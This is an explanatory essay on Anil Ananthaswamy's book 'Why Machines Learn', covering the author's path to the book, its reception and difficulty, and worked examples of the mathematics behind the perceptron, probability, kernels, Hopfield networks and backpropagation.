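# "Why Machines Learn" by Anil Ananthaswamy: its mathematics and its case for public understanding of AI

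## What is the book, and why does it keep the equations?

*Why Machines Learn: The Elegant Math Behind Modern AI* (2024), by Anil Ananthaswamy, is a popular history of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It covers the field from the perceptron, an artificial neuron that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s, to the deep neural networks behind today's chatbots. Unlike most popular science books, it contains equations and proofs. Ananthaswamy includes them partly because he finds them beautiful and partly because he thinks that people who regulate AI need to understand them.

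### From software to science writing and back

Ananthaswamy trained as an electronics and computer engineer at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras and the University of Washington in Seattle, then worked on distributed systems, software that runs across many linked computers. He did not enjoy the work much. In the 1990s he wrote short stories at home after work, according to *Meet Anil Ananthaswamy* (Knight Science Journalism at MIT, 2020). A science-writing course at the University of California, Santa Cruz, which he finished in 2000, led to an internship at *New Scientist* magazine, where he later became a staff writer and deputy news editor. Before turning to AI, he wrote books about telescopes in remote places, the neuroscience of the self, and quantum mechanics.

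Machine learning began to appear in Ananthaswamy's reporting in the mid-2010s. He told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Anil Ananthaswamy on the Mathematics of Neural Nets and AI* (2025), that he had never imagined doing particle physics himself when he wrote about it, but that these algorithms looked like something he could try. A fellowship for science journalists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019–20 gave him the chance. He took an introductory programming class alongside teenagers, and for his project he asked whether a neural network could do what Johannes Kepler did in the early 1600s, when he worked out the laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's observations.

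Kepler had only a few tens of positions for Mars and Jupiter, far too few to train a neural network. As Ananthaswamy recounts in *The Elegant Math of Machine Learning*, he wrote a simple simulation of the solar system and generated ten years of daily planetary positions. After many false starts, he had a network that could predict where Mars would be five years ahead. Ananthaswamy told Carroll that the network's adjustable numbers may contain something close to the laws Kepler found, but the network could not express them as an equation, and he could not extract them himself.

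Then, while confined to his apartment during the pandemic, he started watching university lectures on the theory, especially a 2018 course by Kilian Weinberger at Cornell. An early proof in the field that the perceptron always succeeds under a stated condition made him want to write a book. He proposed it in 2020, well before ChatGPT, and was fairly sure his editor would reject it because of the mathematics. Carroll, who has the same editor and has also published books full of equations, joked that he had softened the editor up.

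### Editions and order of chapters

Dutton published the book in the United States on 16 July 2024, and Allen Lane published it in Britain with "Maths" in the subtitle. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation supported the research and writing. The American paperback followed on 26 August 2025, with an afterword on the transformer, the network design behind large language models (deep neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text). Penguin Random House advertises the afterword as exclusive to that edition. Topping Books lists the British paperback's publication date as 28 August 2025.

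Between a prologue and an epilogue stand twelve chapters:

| Chapter | Title | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desperately Seeking Patterns | 7–25 |
| 2 | We Are All Just Numbers Here . . . | 26–63 |
| 3 | The Bottom of the Bowl | 64–94 |
| 4 | In All Probability | 95–143 |
| 5 | Birds of a Feather | 144–175 |
| 6 | There's Magic in Them Matrices | 176–205 |
| 7 | The Great Kernel Rope Trick | 206–241 |
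| 8 | With a Little Help from Physics | 242–276 |
| 9 | The Man Who Set Back Deep Learning (Not Really) | 277–301 |
| 10 | The Algorithm that Put Paid to a Persistent Myth | 302–345 |
| 11 | The Eyes of a Machine | 346–381 |
| 12 | Terra Incognita | 382–414 |

The longest chapter is on probability. "Deep learning" first appears in a chapter title on page 277, two-thirds of the way through the main text, which may surprise readers who bought the book to learn about ChatGPT. Ananthaswamy defends this balance in *How Did We Get Here?*, arguing that machine learning is a large field and that for decades it relied mostly on other algorithms. Hardback readers who want a long explanation of the transformer will need another source, and could start with the author's conversation with Carroll.

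### A table with a rule in it

Ananthaswamy introduces the basic vocabulary with four rows of numbers and an invitation to find the rule that connects them.

| Row | First input (x1) | Second input (x2) | Output (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Third | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Fourth | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The rule is y = x1 + 2x2. It has the general form y = w1x1 + w2x2, where w1 is 1 and w2 is 2. These two constants are the weights, the numbers in a model that learning adjusts. The four rows are the training data, the examples from which a program learns. Each pair of inputs comes with the right answer, called its label, so this is a small case of supervised learning. The rule also works for inputs that are not in the table. For 5 and 2, it gives 5 + 2 × 2 = 9.

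A reader can find the weights by subtraction. The first two rows have the same x2, and x1 and y both drop by 3 between them, so w1 must be 1. The second row then reads 1 + 2w2 = 5, so w2 is 2, and the remaining rows confirm these weights. With nine inputs, nobody could do this at a glance, so an algorithm is needed. In this field, "learning" means only that an algorithm computes the weights from the data. In Ananthaswamy's practical example, x1 is the number of bedrooms in a house, x2 is its floor area and y is its price.

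He mentions in passing that other relationships also fit the table, a point that deserves more attention than he gives it there. For example, the formula y = x1 + 2x2 + x1(x1 − 1)(x1 − 2)(x1 − 4) matches all four rows, because its last term is zero whenever x1 is 0, 1, 2 or 4. For the inputs 5 and 2, it gives 69. The table gives no reason to prefer 9 to 69. The answer 9 rests on the assumption that the relationship is linear, meaning that the formula only multiplies each input by a constant and adds the results. A perfect fit to the training set does not guarantee generalization, the researchers' term for good performance on data outside that set.

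Extending this example to images requires vectors. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point or an arrow in space. The inputs (5, 2) form one vector and the weights (1, 2) another. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives their dot product, 5 × 1 + 2 × 2, which is 9 again. A photograph can also be written as a vector. Ananthaswamy's example is a grey picture of a cat, 100 by 100 pixels, in which each pixel has a value from 0 for black to 255 for white. Lined up in a row, these values form a list of 10,000 numbers, or a single point in a space with 10,000 axes.

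An artificial neuron takes in a vector, computes a weighted sum of its entries, adds a constant and outputs a value that depends on whether the total passes a threshold. A neural network connects many neurons so that the outputs of some become the inputs of others, and a deep neural network arranges them in several layers. Training a network on labelled pictures of cats means adjusting its weights until its output nearly always matches the label. The table had two weights, while Ananthaswamy told Carroll that the large language models of 2025 had close to a trillion, though he did not know the exact figures.

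### How he teaches the mathematics

Ananthaswamy draws on four branches of mathematics: linear algebra, which deals with vectors and grids of numbers called matrices; calculus, which deals with rates of change; probability and statistics; and optimization theory, which deals with making a quantity, such as a model's error, as small as possible. Most of this mathematics is old. Carroll remarks that the field needed only classical mathematics, applied in spaces with so many dimensions that only computers can handle it. The difficulty rises slowly. To help readers at the start, Ananthaswamy writes x1 on one line without a subscript, though he knows purists will cringe, and leaves some questions open for them to try.

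Ananthaswamy also repeats himself on purpose. In the prologue, he compares this repetition to training a neural network, which passes over the same data many times, and says that he too understood things only on a later pass. Chapter 2, for example, presents the same vector addition in three ways. First, a man walks five miles and ends up four miles east and three miles north of his start, since √(4² + 3²) = 5. He then walks straight to a point two miles farther east and six miles farther north. He has now walked 11.32 miles and is at (6, 9), which is 10.82 miles from his start. On the next page, the same two vectors represent the accelerations that two forces give an object, and Newton's parallelogram of forces again gives (6, 9). On the page after that, the reader gets the same sum by adding two columns of numbers, without arrows.

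The book tells stories from history between the equations. The Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton, who cut a formula into a Dublin bridge in 1843, appears because he gave vectors their name. In another story, Rosenblatt is in a car with a student who can barely drive, trying to persuade a policeman that he is a professor. The hardest proofs are in codas at the ends of chapters. Ananthaswamy told Carroll that he borrowed a trick for these from Somerset Maugham, who tells readers of his novel *The Razor's Edge* that they may skip a certain chapter, but that he would not have written the book without it. The coda with the perceptron proof opens with a similar note.

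Ananthaswamy includes proofs partly because he modeled the book on *The Theoretical Minimum*, a series in which the physicist Leonard Susskind sets out the least mathematics that a reader needs to understand physics properly. Ananthaswamy wanted to do the same for machine learning. He gives another reason in the prologue. When The New York Times reported on the perceptron in 1958, it noted that Rosenblatt could explain the machine's learning "only in highly technical terms", but it gave none of them. The book is meant to supply the explanation that the article left out.

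He also believes the mathematics is simple enough to share. He cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who read papers on deep learning as an undergraduate and was puzzled to find them easier than his coursework. Ananthaswamy concedes that Sutskever was already an able mathematician. The astrophysicist Ethan Siegel, who interviewed Ananthaswamy for the website Big Think, asked what was so elegant about tools that every physics student learns in the first two years of university. Ananthaswamy answered that elegance is subjective and that he finds it more in the theorems and proofs than in the tools.

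That preference also explains the title. In *Anil Ananthaswamy*, a conversation with the physicist Brian Keating, he admitted that the "why" is a "writerly conceit". He considers an algorithm the how, and the mathematics that shows it must work the why. David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, had heard this argument in Bangalore and rejected it, saying there was only a how. Ananthaswamy seems to have the better case for the perceptron, since running the algorithm shows that it worked on some data, while the proof gives the condition under which it must work on any data. The title is harder to justify for large networks, and he warns in the prologue that their behaviour seems to break some of the field's basic ideas.

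### How hard is it to read?

Reviewers disagreed about whether the plan succeeds. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly called the book an "impenetrable primer" in its review, *Why Machines Learn* (2024), three months before the book came out. The reviewer found the proofs dense and the biographical passages little help, complained that eigenvectors are "never satisfactorily defined", and expected that anyone without an advanced degree in mathematics would be unable to follow the material. One of the few parts the reviewer liked was the story of how statisticians compared vocabulary to decide whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton wrote the disputed Federalist Papers.

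An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks but keeps on the same line. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), which points the same way, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. It turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), which points in a different direction, so (1, 0) is not. Universities teach this in a first course on linear algebra, so the remark about an advanced degree is an exaggeration. The complaint about the definition is more serious, because readers who don't understand eigenvectors will be lost in chapter 6. There Ananthaswamy illustrates principal component analysis, a method that uses eigenvectors to find the directions in which data vary most, with recordings of brain activity.

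Kirkus Reviews judged *Why Machines Learn* "demanding but rewarding". Its reviewer thought a strong background in statistics and calculus would help, but that the illustrations make the material accessible to anyone willing to immerse themselves in it. The review ends by calling the book a "challenging and illuminating overview", which Ananthaswamy's page of collected praise quotes without the word "challenging".

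Matt Hodgson's review in Physics World, *Goats, sports cars and game shows*, was the warmest of the three. He liked the frequent recaps and the examples, which he found came just as the reader starts to wonder. He singles out the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is right only one time in three, though most people think the odds are even. Physics World's readers tend to know linear algebra already, yet even Hodgson says that the rewards go to those who put in time and effort.

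Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, calls the book a masterpiece that people with a rudimentary knowledge of the field can follow, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell praise it almost as highly. But none of them can easily read it as a novice would, so their endorsements are little evidence of how beginners will find it. Dubach's blog post *Book Review* is more useful here. He admits that he did not absorb all of the book. He found that the early chapters mostly prepare the reader for the later ones, and that one sometimes needs a pencil. Keating, who counted more than 400 equations, recommends print over the audiobook.

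In *How Did We Get Here?*, Ananthaswamy says that a reader who once studied calculus, algebra and trigonometry has "more than enough" background, and that one can follow the ideas without that background. In *Quick Answers to Quick Questions* (2025), he told Rangaswami that basic mathematics lets someone choose sensibly among models and data, while designing new models requires much more. The book aims at the basic mathematics.

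The opening chapters suggest that Ananthaswamy is about right on the prerequisites and somewhat optimistic about readers who lack them. He explains the summation sign when it appears on page 11, but by page 34 he assumes the reader knows what a cosine is. The book probably best suits someone who studied calculus, has forgotten half of it and does not mind working through a page twice, such as an engineering student, a programmer or a science journalist. Someone who stopped at school algebra can enjoy the history and all of chapter 1, but is likely to struggle in chapter 2. Many of the politicians and ordinary consumers he hopes to reach must be in that position.

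## How does the book explain learning as drawing boundaries between data?

The first machine in *Why Machines Learn* is an artificial neuron from 1943 that cannot learn. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch developed it with Walter Pitts, a teenage runaway and gifted logician who lived with McCulloch's family. The neuron adds up its inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs and a threshold of 2, it computes logical AND, because both inputs must be 1. With a threshold of 1, it computes OR, which Ananthaswamy leaves for the reader to work out. Networks of these neurons can carry out any digital computation.

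McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, worked out by hand how to wire such networks. One of their examples reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for only a moment, but cold if it stays there. In their network, a "heat" neuron fires if the cold receptor was active at one moment and silent at the next, and a "cold" neuron fires if the receptor stayed active for two moments in a row. The wiring never changes. McCulloch and Pitts knew that learning alters real brains, but they argued that a fixed network could formally replace a changing one. They did not offer this as an explanation of how brains learn.

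### A neuron that corrects itself

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron can find its own settings. In *The Perceptron* (1958), Rosenblatt presented it as a theory of a hypothetical nervous system. He also built a machine, the Mark I, that learned to tell letters apart in 400-pixel images. Commercial devices could already read printed characters, but Rosenblatt's former student George Nagy told Ananthaswamy that the Mark I mattered because it learned to do so from its mistakes.

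Unlike the 1943 neuron, a perceptron accepts any numbers as inputs and gives each a weight. It outputs +1 if the weighted sum plus a constant, the bias, is above zero, and −1 otherwise. In the book's example, the inputs are a person's body weight and height, and the label records whether a doctor considers the person obese. The perceptron has to find a straight line on the graph that separates the obese people from everyone else. If such a line exists, the data are linearly separable.

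The weighted sum is the dot product of the weights and the point. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives (4, 0) · (5, 5) = 20. Multiplying the lengths of the two arrows by the cosine of the angle between them gives the same answer, 4 × 5√2 × 1/√2 = 20. The cosine is positive when the angle is below 90 degrees, zero at 90 and negative above it. So if the bias is zero, the boundary consists of all the points at right angles to the weights, and the sign of the dot product shows which side a point is on. The same geometry works with a nonzero bias, because Ananthaswamy treats the bias as one more weight, attached to an extra input that always equals 1, according to *Detour*, a blogger's summary of the book's second chapter.

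Learning takes one rule. After a mistake on a point x with label y, add yx to the weights. In other words, add the point if its label is +1 and subtract it if its label is −1. Here is the whole training run for two points, (2, 1) with label +1 and (1, 2) with label −1:

| Weights | Point | Label | Dot product | Output | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 1) | +1 | 0 | −1, wrong | (2, 1) |
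| (2, 1) | (1, 2) | −1 | 4 | +1, wrong | (1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | (2, 1) | +1 | 1 | +1, right | no change |
| (1, −1) | (1, 2) | −1 | −1 | −1, right | no change |

After two corrections, the weights put the boundary on the diagonal line x1 = x2, with one point on each side. Each correction moves the misclassified point's dot product in the right direction by the square of the point's length. For (1, 2), that square is 5, so the dot product goes from 4 to −1. But with more points, correcting for one can cause another to be misclassified, so it is not obvious that the process ever ends.

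### Why the mistakes must stop

According to *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), Albert Novikoff's 1962 theorem gave Rosenblatt's algorithm a firm mathematical basis. Suppose that some boundary through the origin separates the two classes. Let u be an arrow of length 1 at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the +1 side. Let g be the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, and let R be the distance from the origin to the farthest training point. The weights w start at zero, and M is the number of mistakes so far.

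The dot product w · u is how far the weights extend in the direction of u. Each mistake on a point x adds y(x · u) to w · u. This amount is the distance of x from the boundary, so it is at least g. After M mistakes, w · u is at least Mg.

Now take the squared length of the weights. A mistake changes it from w · w to

(w + yx) · (w + yx) = w · w + 2y(w · x) + x · x.

The middle term cannot be positive, because the perceptron had x on the wrong side or exactly on the boundary. The last term is at most R², so after M mistakes the squared length is at most MR² and the length is at most R√M.

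An arrow cannot reach farther in any direction than its own length, so Mg ≤ R√M. Squaring both sides and dividing by M and g² gives

M ≤ R²/g².

The reach grows at least in proportion to M and the length at most in proportion to √M, so the mistakes must stop before the reach exceeds the length. In the example, both points have squared length 5 and lie 1/√2 from the diagonal, so g² is 1/2 and the bound is 10 mistakes. The perceptron made only 2. *Detour* gives the bound in the book's form, 1/g², which requires first dividing every point by the length of the longest. Here that reduces g² to 1/10, so the bound is still 10.

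Training ends after a pass through the data without a mistake, so ten mistakes mean at most eleven passes. A margin ten times narrower would raise the bound on mistakes a hundredfold. The formula doesn't include the number of inputs, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, so the bound for 400 pixels can be as low as the bound for two numbers.

This proof made Ananthaswamy want to write the book. It uses only simple operations on vectors, yet it shows in advance that a machine will succeed. He told Keating that he then looked for other theorems he could build a history around.

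The guarantee covers only data that a boundary of this kind can separate, and Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013) note in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* that real data typically can't be separated this way. Without a separating boundary, every pass contains at least one mistake, so the weights never settle. They also give bounds on the number of mistakes in this case, but these grow with the total amount by which the misclassified points fall short of the margin. Each new pass can add to that total, so the bounds don't guarantee that repeated training will end.

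The theorem also does not cover new points. The weights (2, −3) separate the two training points just as the learned weights (1, −1) do. But for the new point (5, 4), the learned weights give a dot product of 1 and the weights (2, −3) give −2, so the two sets of weights assign the point to opposite classes. Ananthaswamy hints at this problem when he asks how many lines would separate the people on his graph.

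If the examples are independent draws from one source, the perceptron's error on new points can be limited. Mohri and Rostamizadeh survey a result that does this for a well-chosen version of the weights from the training run. With 95% confidence, the error rate on future draws is at most the share of mistakes during training plus about 22 percentage points after 10,000 examples, or 2.5 points after a million. The guarantee is therefore weak for small data sets, although the perceptron often does much better in practice. It does not apply when the source changes. In his interview with Siegel, Ananthaswamy gives the example of an image system trained only on Caucasian faces, which cannot generate Chinese or Indian ones.

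### What the best possible guess would be

Often no boundary, straight or curved, can separate the classes perfectly. Chapter 4 illustrates probability with measurements of penguins, and two penguins of different species can have bills of the same size. It then makes sense to ask which species is more probable given the measurements. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of each possible explanation, in this case each species. The explanation's probability before the evidence is multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true, and the result is divided by the sum of these products for all the explanations.

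The Monty Hall problem is a good test of the theorem because intuition fails badly on it. Hodgson quotes the book's remark that the mathematician Paul Erdős "reacted as if he'd been stung by a bee" on hearing the answer. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat.

| Car is behind | Probability before | Probability that the host opens door 3 | Product | Probability after |
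|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others, so he picks door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, he must open door 3. Dividing by the products' total, 1/2, gives 1/3 for staying and 2/3 for switching. The example shows that the meaning of evidence depends on how it came about. If the host had opened door 3 at random and happened to reveal a goat, the first two rows would both have 1/2 in the third column, and the popular answer of even odds would be correct. Hodgson draws a less precise lesson, that machine learning bypasses flawed human intuition.

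The best possible classifier chooses the most probable class for every point, but it still makes errors. If 95% of the penguins with certain measurements are Adélies, the best guess is "Adélie", which is wrong 5% of the time. No classifier can do better without measuring something else. In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities, so a method has to estimate them from data or classify points without them.

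### Copying the nearest neighbour

One simple way around them is to give each new point the label of the closest training point. This method needs no training and can follow a boundary of any shape. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that with unlimited data its error is at most 2e(1 − e) for two classes, where e is the error of the best possible classifier. If e is 5%, the error is at most 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%.

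With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour is almost identical to the new point, so its label is a second draw from the same probabilities. If those are 95% and 5%, the new point can have the common label and its neighbour the rare one, or the reverse. Each case has a probability of 4.75%, so the labels differ 9.5% of the time. Cover and Hart assumed conditions on the distribution of the data, but Devroye (1981) showed in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* that these are unnecessary. A vote among several neighbours usually helps. With three, and the same probabilities everywhere, the error in the limit falls to about 5.7%.

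Unlimited data is hard to approximate, and each added dimension makes it harder. If points are spread evenly through a square, a smaller square that holds 1% of them needs sides one-tenth as long. In the ten-dimensional equivalent, the sides must be 63% as long, and in a hundred dimensions 95%. With that many dimensions, a neighbourhood that contains any data covers almost the full range of every measurement, so there is little reason to expect its points to share a label.

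Distances between random points also become nearly equal as the number of dimensions grows. In the 10,000-dimensional space of grey 100-by-100-pixel pictures, random points with each coordinate between 0 and 1 lie about 40.8 apart on average, with a typical deviation of only about 0.24, so the nearest point is hardly nearer than the rest.

In real pictures, however, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the data vary mostly in a much smaller number of directions. Principal component analysis finds those directions. Take the four points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose average is (0, 0). The average square of each coordinate is 5, and the average product of the two coordinates is 4. These numbers form a matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The matrix stretches its eigenvector (1, 1) ninefold and leaves its other eigenvector, (1, −1), unchanged. The stretching factors,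 9 and 1, are the variances along those directions, so recording only each point's position along (1, 1) halves the data and keeps 90% of the variation.

Collapsing dimensions can reveal patterns, as Hodgson says, but it can also erase them. The points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) now have the same position, zero, so no later step can separate them. Principal component analysis does not use the labels, so it can discard a small difference that separates the classes.

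### The widest margin, and a detour through higher dimensions

Like the perceptron, support vector machines draw a straight boundary, but they choose the one with the widest margin. For the points (2, 1) and (1, 2), that is the diagonal, which passes 0.71 from each. The weights (3, −2) also separate the points, but their boundary passes only 0.28 from (1, 2), so a small error in measuring that point could put it on the wrong side. The perceptron found the widest margin in this example by luck, since its rule stops at any boundary that separates the points. The training points closest to the widest-margin boundary are called support vectors, and they alone determine where it lies.

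Looking for a wide margin doesn't help when no straight boundary separates the data. Suppose that (3, 3) and (−3, −3) are labeled +1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are labeled −1. Both pairs have their midpoint at the origin, so no line can separate them, and a plain perceptron fails. But mapping each point (x1, x2) to (x1², √2x1x2, x2²) in three dimensions makes the middle coordinate positive for the first pair and negative for the second, so a plane can separate them.

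Computing the new positions soon becomes expensive. For a picture of 10,000 pixels, the squares and products of pairs number about 50 million. A kernel avoids the work by giving the dot product in the larger space directly from the original points. For this space, the kernel is (a · b)². Take a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1):

- By the long route, a moves to (1, 2√2, 4) and b to (9, 3√2, 1). Their dot product is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25.
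- By the kernel, a · b = 3 + 2 = 5, and 5² = 25.

For the picture, computing the kernel takes one ordinary dot product and one squaring. Ananthaswamy told Siegel that he finds this idea as beautiful as the convergence proof, and that some kernels correspond to spaces with infinitely many dimensions.

The trick works only if an algorithm can do all its calculations with dot products. The perceptron can, because its weights are a sum of the points it misclassified, each with a plus or minus sign. It can classify a new point by adding up that point's dot products with the misclassified points, using the same signs, without computing the weights. Mohri and Rostamizadeh describe this kernel perceptron. On the four points above, it makes a single mistake, on (3, 3). After that, the kernel of (3, 3) with (−3, −3) is 324, which gives +1, and its kernel with each of the other two points is 0, which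 gives −1. Support vector machines use the same substitution, which Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik combined with the widest margin in 1992.

Moving into a huge space need not cause the trouble that ruins nearest neighbours, because Novikoff's bound depends only on the margin and the lengths of the points. Theorists still rely on this property. *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026), which studies how to learn circuits with three layers of logic gates, applies the perceptron to a large set of derived features, so the bound must not grow with the number of features.

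Someone still has to choose the kernel, and a more elaborate one is not always better. The kernel (a · b)² maps (2, 1) and (−2, −1) to the same point, because the minus signs cancel when the coordinates are squared or multiplied together. If the two points have different labels, a support vector machine with this kernel cannot separate them, although an ordinary perceptron can after one mistake.

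## How does the book get from early networks to deep learning, and what does it leave unexplained?

Someone has to choose a kernel's larger space in advance. A second layer of neurons lets a network build its own space, but researchers didn't work out how to train such a network until the 1980s. Ananthaswamy's account of the delay starts with four points.

### Four points and a lost decade

The logical function XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. On a graph, (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong to one class and (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the other, so each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. A perceptron with weights w1 and w2 and bias b has to meet four conditions:

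- For (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0. Together these give w1 + w2 + 2b > 0.
- For (0, 0) and (1, 1), it needs b ≤ 0 and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0. Together these give w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0.

No choice of weights and threshold lets a single neuron compute XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Adding a second layer solves the problem. One neuron in the first layer computes OR, another computes AND, and the output neuron fires when OR is on and AND is off.

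In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single layer cannot compute XOR and included the proof that the perceptron succeeds on separable data. Ananthaswamy told Carroll that the pair did something "kind of underhanded" when they "insinuated", without proof, that networks with more layers would fail too. Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks can represent XOR, since McCulloch and Pitts had designed networks for this kind of logic in 1943, but they had doubts about learning in such networks. They said their intuitive judgment was that extending the perceptron to more layers would be sterile, and they called for research to settle the question.

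Funding for neural networks dried up in the 1970s, a period known as the first "AI winter". Ananthaswamy calls it a legend that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* killed the research, though he thinks it contributed. He also repeats a suspicion that the two wanted the funding for symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, but says he doesn't know how true this is. Geoffrey Hinton, who kept working on layered networks, thought Minsky and Papert had misled people.

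The lack of a training method probably mattered at least as much. Rosenblatt's rule corrects a neuron by comparing its output with the right answer. In a layered network, the right answers are known only for the final outputs, so the rule cannot correct neurons in the middle, or "hidden", layers.

### Rolling downhill to a memory

Interest revived in 1982, when the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores memories. Each neuron has the value 1 or −1 and is connected to every other neuron. To store a pattern, Hopfield set the weight between two neurons to the product of their values in that pattern. For the pattern (1, −1, 1), the weight is −1 between the first and second neurons, 1 between the first and third, and −1 between the second and third.

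Hopfield borrowed the idea of energy from the physics of magnets. To calculate a network's energy, one multiplies the weight between each pair of neurons by their two current values, adds up the results and reverses the sign. The stored pattern gives 1 for each of the three pairs, so its energy is −3. Corrupting the second value produces the state (1, 1, 1), which gives −1, 1 and −1, so its energy is +1.

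Each neuron then adds up the other neurons' values, multiplied by the weights, and takes the sign of the total. The second neuron's total is −1 − 1 = −2, so it flips to −1, while the other two have totals of 0 and stay as they are. This restores the pattern and brings the energy back to −3. Every flip lowers the energy by twice the size of the neuron's total, here by 4, and three neurons have only eight possible states, so the process has to stop.

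The network can settle on the wrong pattern. The reversed pattern (−1, 1, −1) also has energy −3, because changing every sign leaves the products unchanged. Starting from (1, 1, −1), which has two errors, the network settles on this reversed pattern. Ananthaswamy's larger example is a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels, with one neuron for each pixel.

Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton. The weights in Hopfield's network come from a formula, so it did not solve the problem of training hidden layers, and today's chatbots don't use it. But its picture of a system moving downhill through a landscape also applies to modern training, where the weights change and the height represents the error.

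### Learning from the size of a mistake

Bernard Widrow, a young professor at Stanford, and Ted Hoff, who had come to ask about a PhD, devised an early version of this method in the late 1950s. According to Ananthaswamy, they worked it out at a blackboard in about two hours and tested it on an analog computer. They bought parts at an electronics shop that weekend and had a working artificial neuron by Monday morning.

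The perceptron's rule responds only to whether an answer is wrong. Widrow and Hoff's algorithm also uses how wrong it is, measured by the squared difference between the target and the weighted sum. With one weight w, an input of 1 and a target of 3, the error is (3 − w)², a bowl-shaped curve with its lowest point at w = 3. Its slope is −2(3 − w), which is −6 at w = 0. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so a step size of 0.1 takes w from 0 to 0.6, and each further step closes a fifth of the remaining distance. With a step size above 1, each step would land farther from the lowest point than the last.

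Widrow and Hoff updated the weights after each example, so they had only a rough estimate of the error's slope over all the data. Ananthaswamy calls this an extremely noisy form of stochastic gradient descent, the modern method that estimates the slope from a small batch of examples.

On the XOR points, the perceptron would keep changing its weights forever, while gradient descent on the average error can settle at a minimum. If the classes have targets of 1 and 0, that minimum is at weights of 0 and a bias of 1/2. The neuron then outputs 1/2 for every point, so it can't distinguish the classes, and better training could not make a single layer do so.

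### Sending the error backwards

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* that showed how to train the hidden layers by backpropagation. To do this, they had to replace the neuron's sharp threshold with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A neuron that jumps from 0 to 1 has a flat output on both sides of the jump, so a small change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, and the slope doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Many later networks use a simpler unit that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

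The whole calculation takes only a few lines for a network with one such hidden unit. In this example, the input is 1, the target is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second weight is 2.

- **Forward:** The hidden unit outputs 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The network outputs 2 × 0.5 = 1. The squared error is (1 − 2)² = 1.
- **Output:** The error changes with the output at a rate of 2 × (1 − 2) = −2.
- **Second weight:** The output changes with this weight at a rate equal to the hidden value, 0.5. The gradient is −2 × 0.5 = −1.
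- **First weight:** The output changes with the hidden value at a rate of 2, and the hidden value changes with this weight at a rate of 1, the input. The gradient is −2 × 2 × 1 = −4.

Multiplying rates along a chain like this is the chain rule of calculus. A step of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.9 and 2.1, which makes the output 1.89 and reduces the error from 1 to 0.0121.

Both gradients use the same −2, which the algorithm computes once and passes back. This reuse makes large networks practical. Backpropagation finds all the gradients with one pass forward and one back, whereas testing each weight separately would take a trillion runs for a network with a trillion weights. Ananthaswamy told Carroll that similar ideas were already used in rocketry in the 1960s.

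The perceptron's guarantee of finding a solution when one exists does not carry over. If the first weight starts at −0.5, the hidden unit outputs 0 and both gradients are 0, so the weights never change and the error stays at 4. The error surface is also no longer bowl-shaped. The weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give the correct output of 2, but the weights halfway between them, (1.5, 1.5), give 2.25.

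Ananthaswamy told Keating that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent may help the weights escape poor minima of the loss. This is at most part of the answer, because *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites experiments in which large networks did nearly as well without that randomness, using all the data at every step.

### What one hidden layer can do

In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with a single hidden layer of sigmoid neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, if it has enough neurons. This is easy to see for a function of one input, because a steep sigmoid is nearly a step, a step up and a step down make a block, and enough narrow blocks can approximate any curve.

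*How Machines Learn by Anil Ananthaswamy* (2025), a reader's notes on the book, shortens this to "any function", which drops the condition of continuity. Cybenko's proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't tell an engineer how many neurons to use or how to find the weights. The theorem also doesn't explain generalization. A network can approximate either of the two formulas that fit the book's opening table, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the sensible one.

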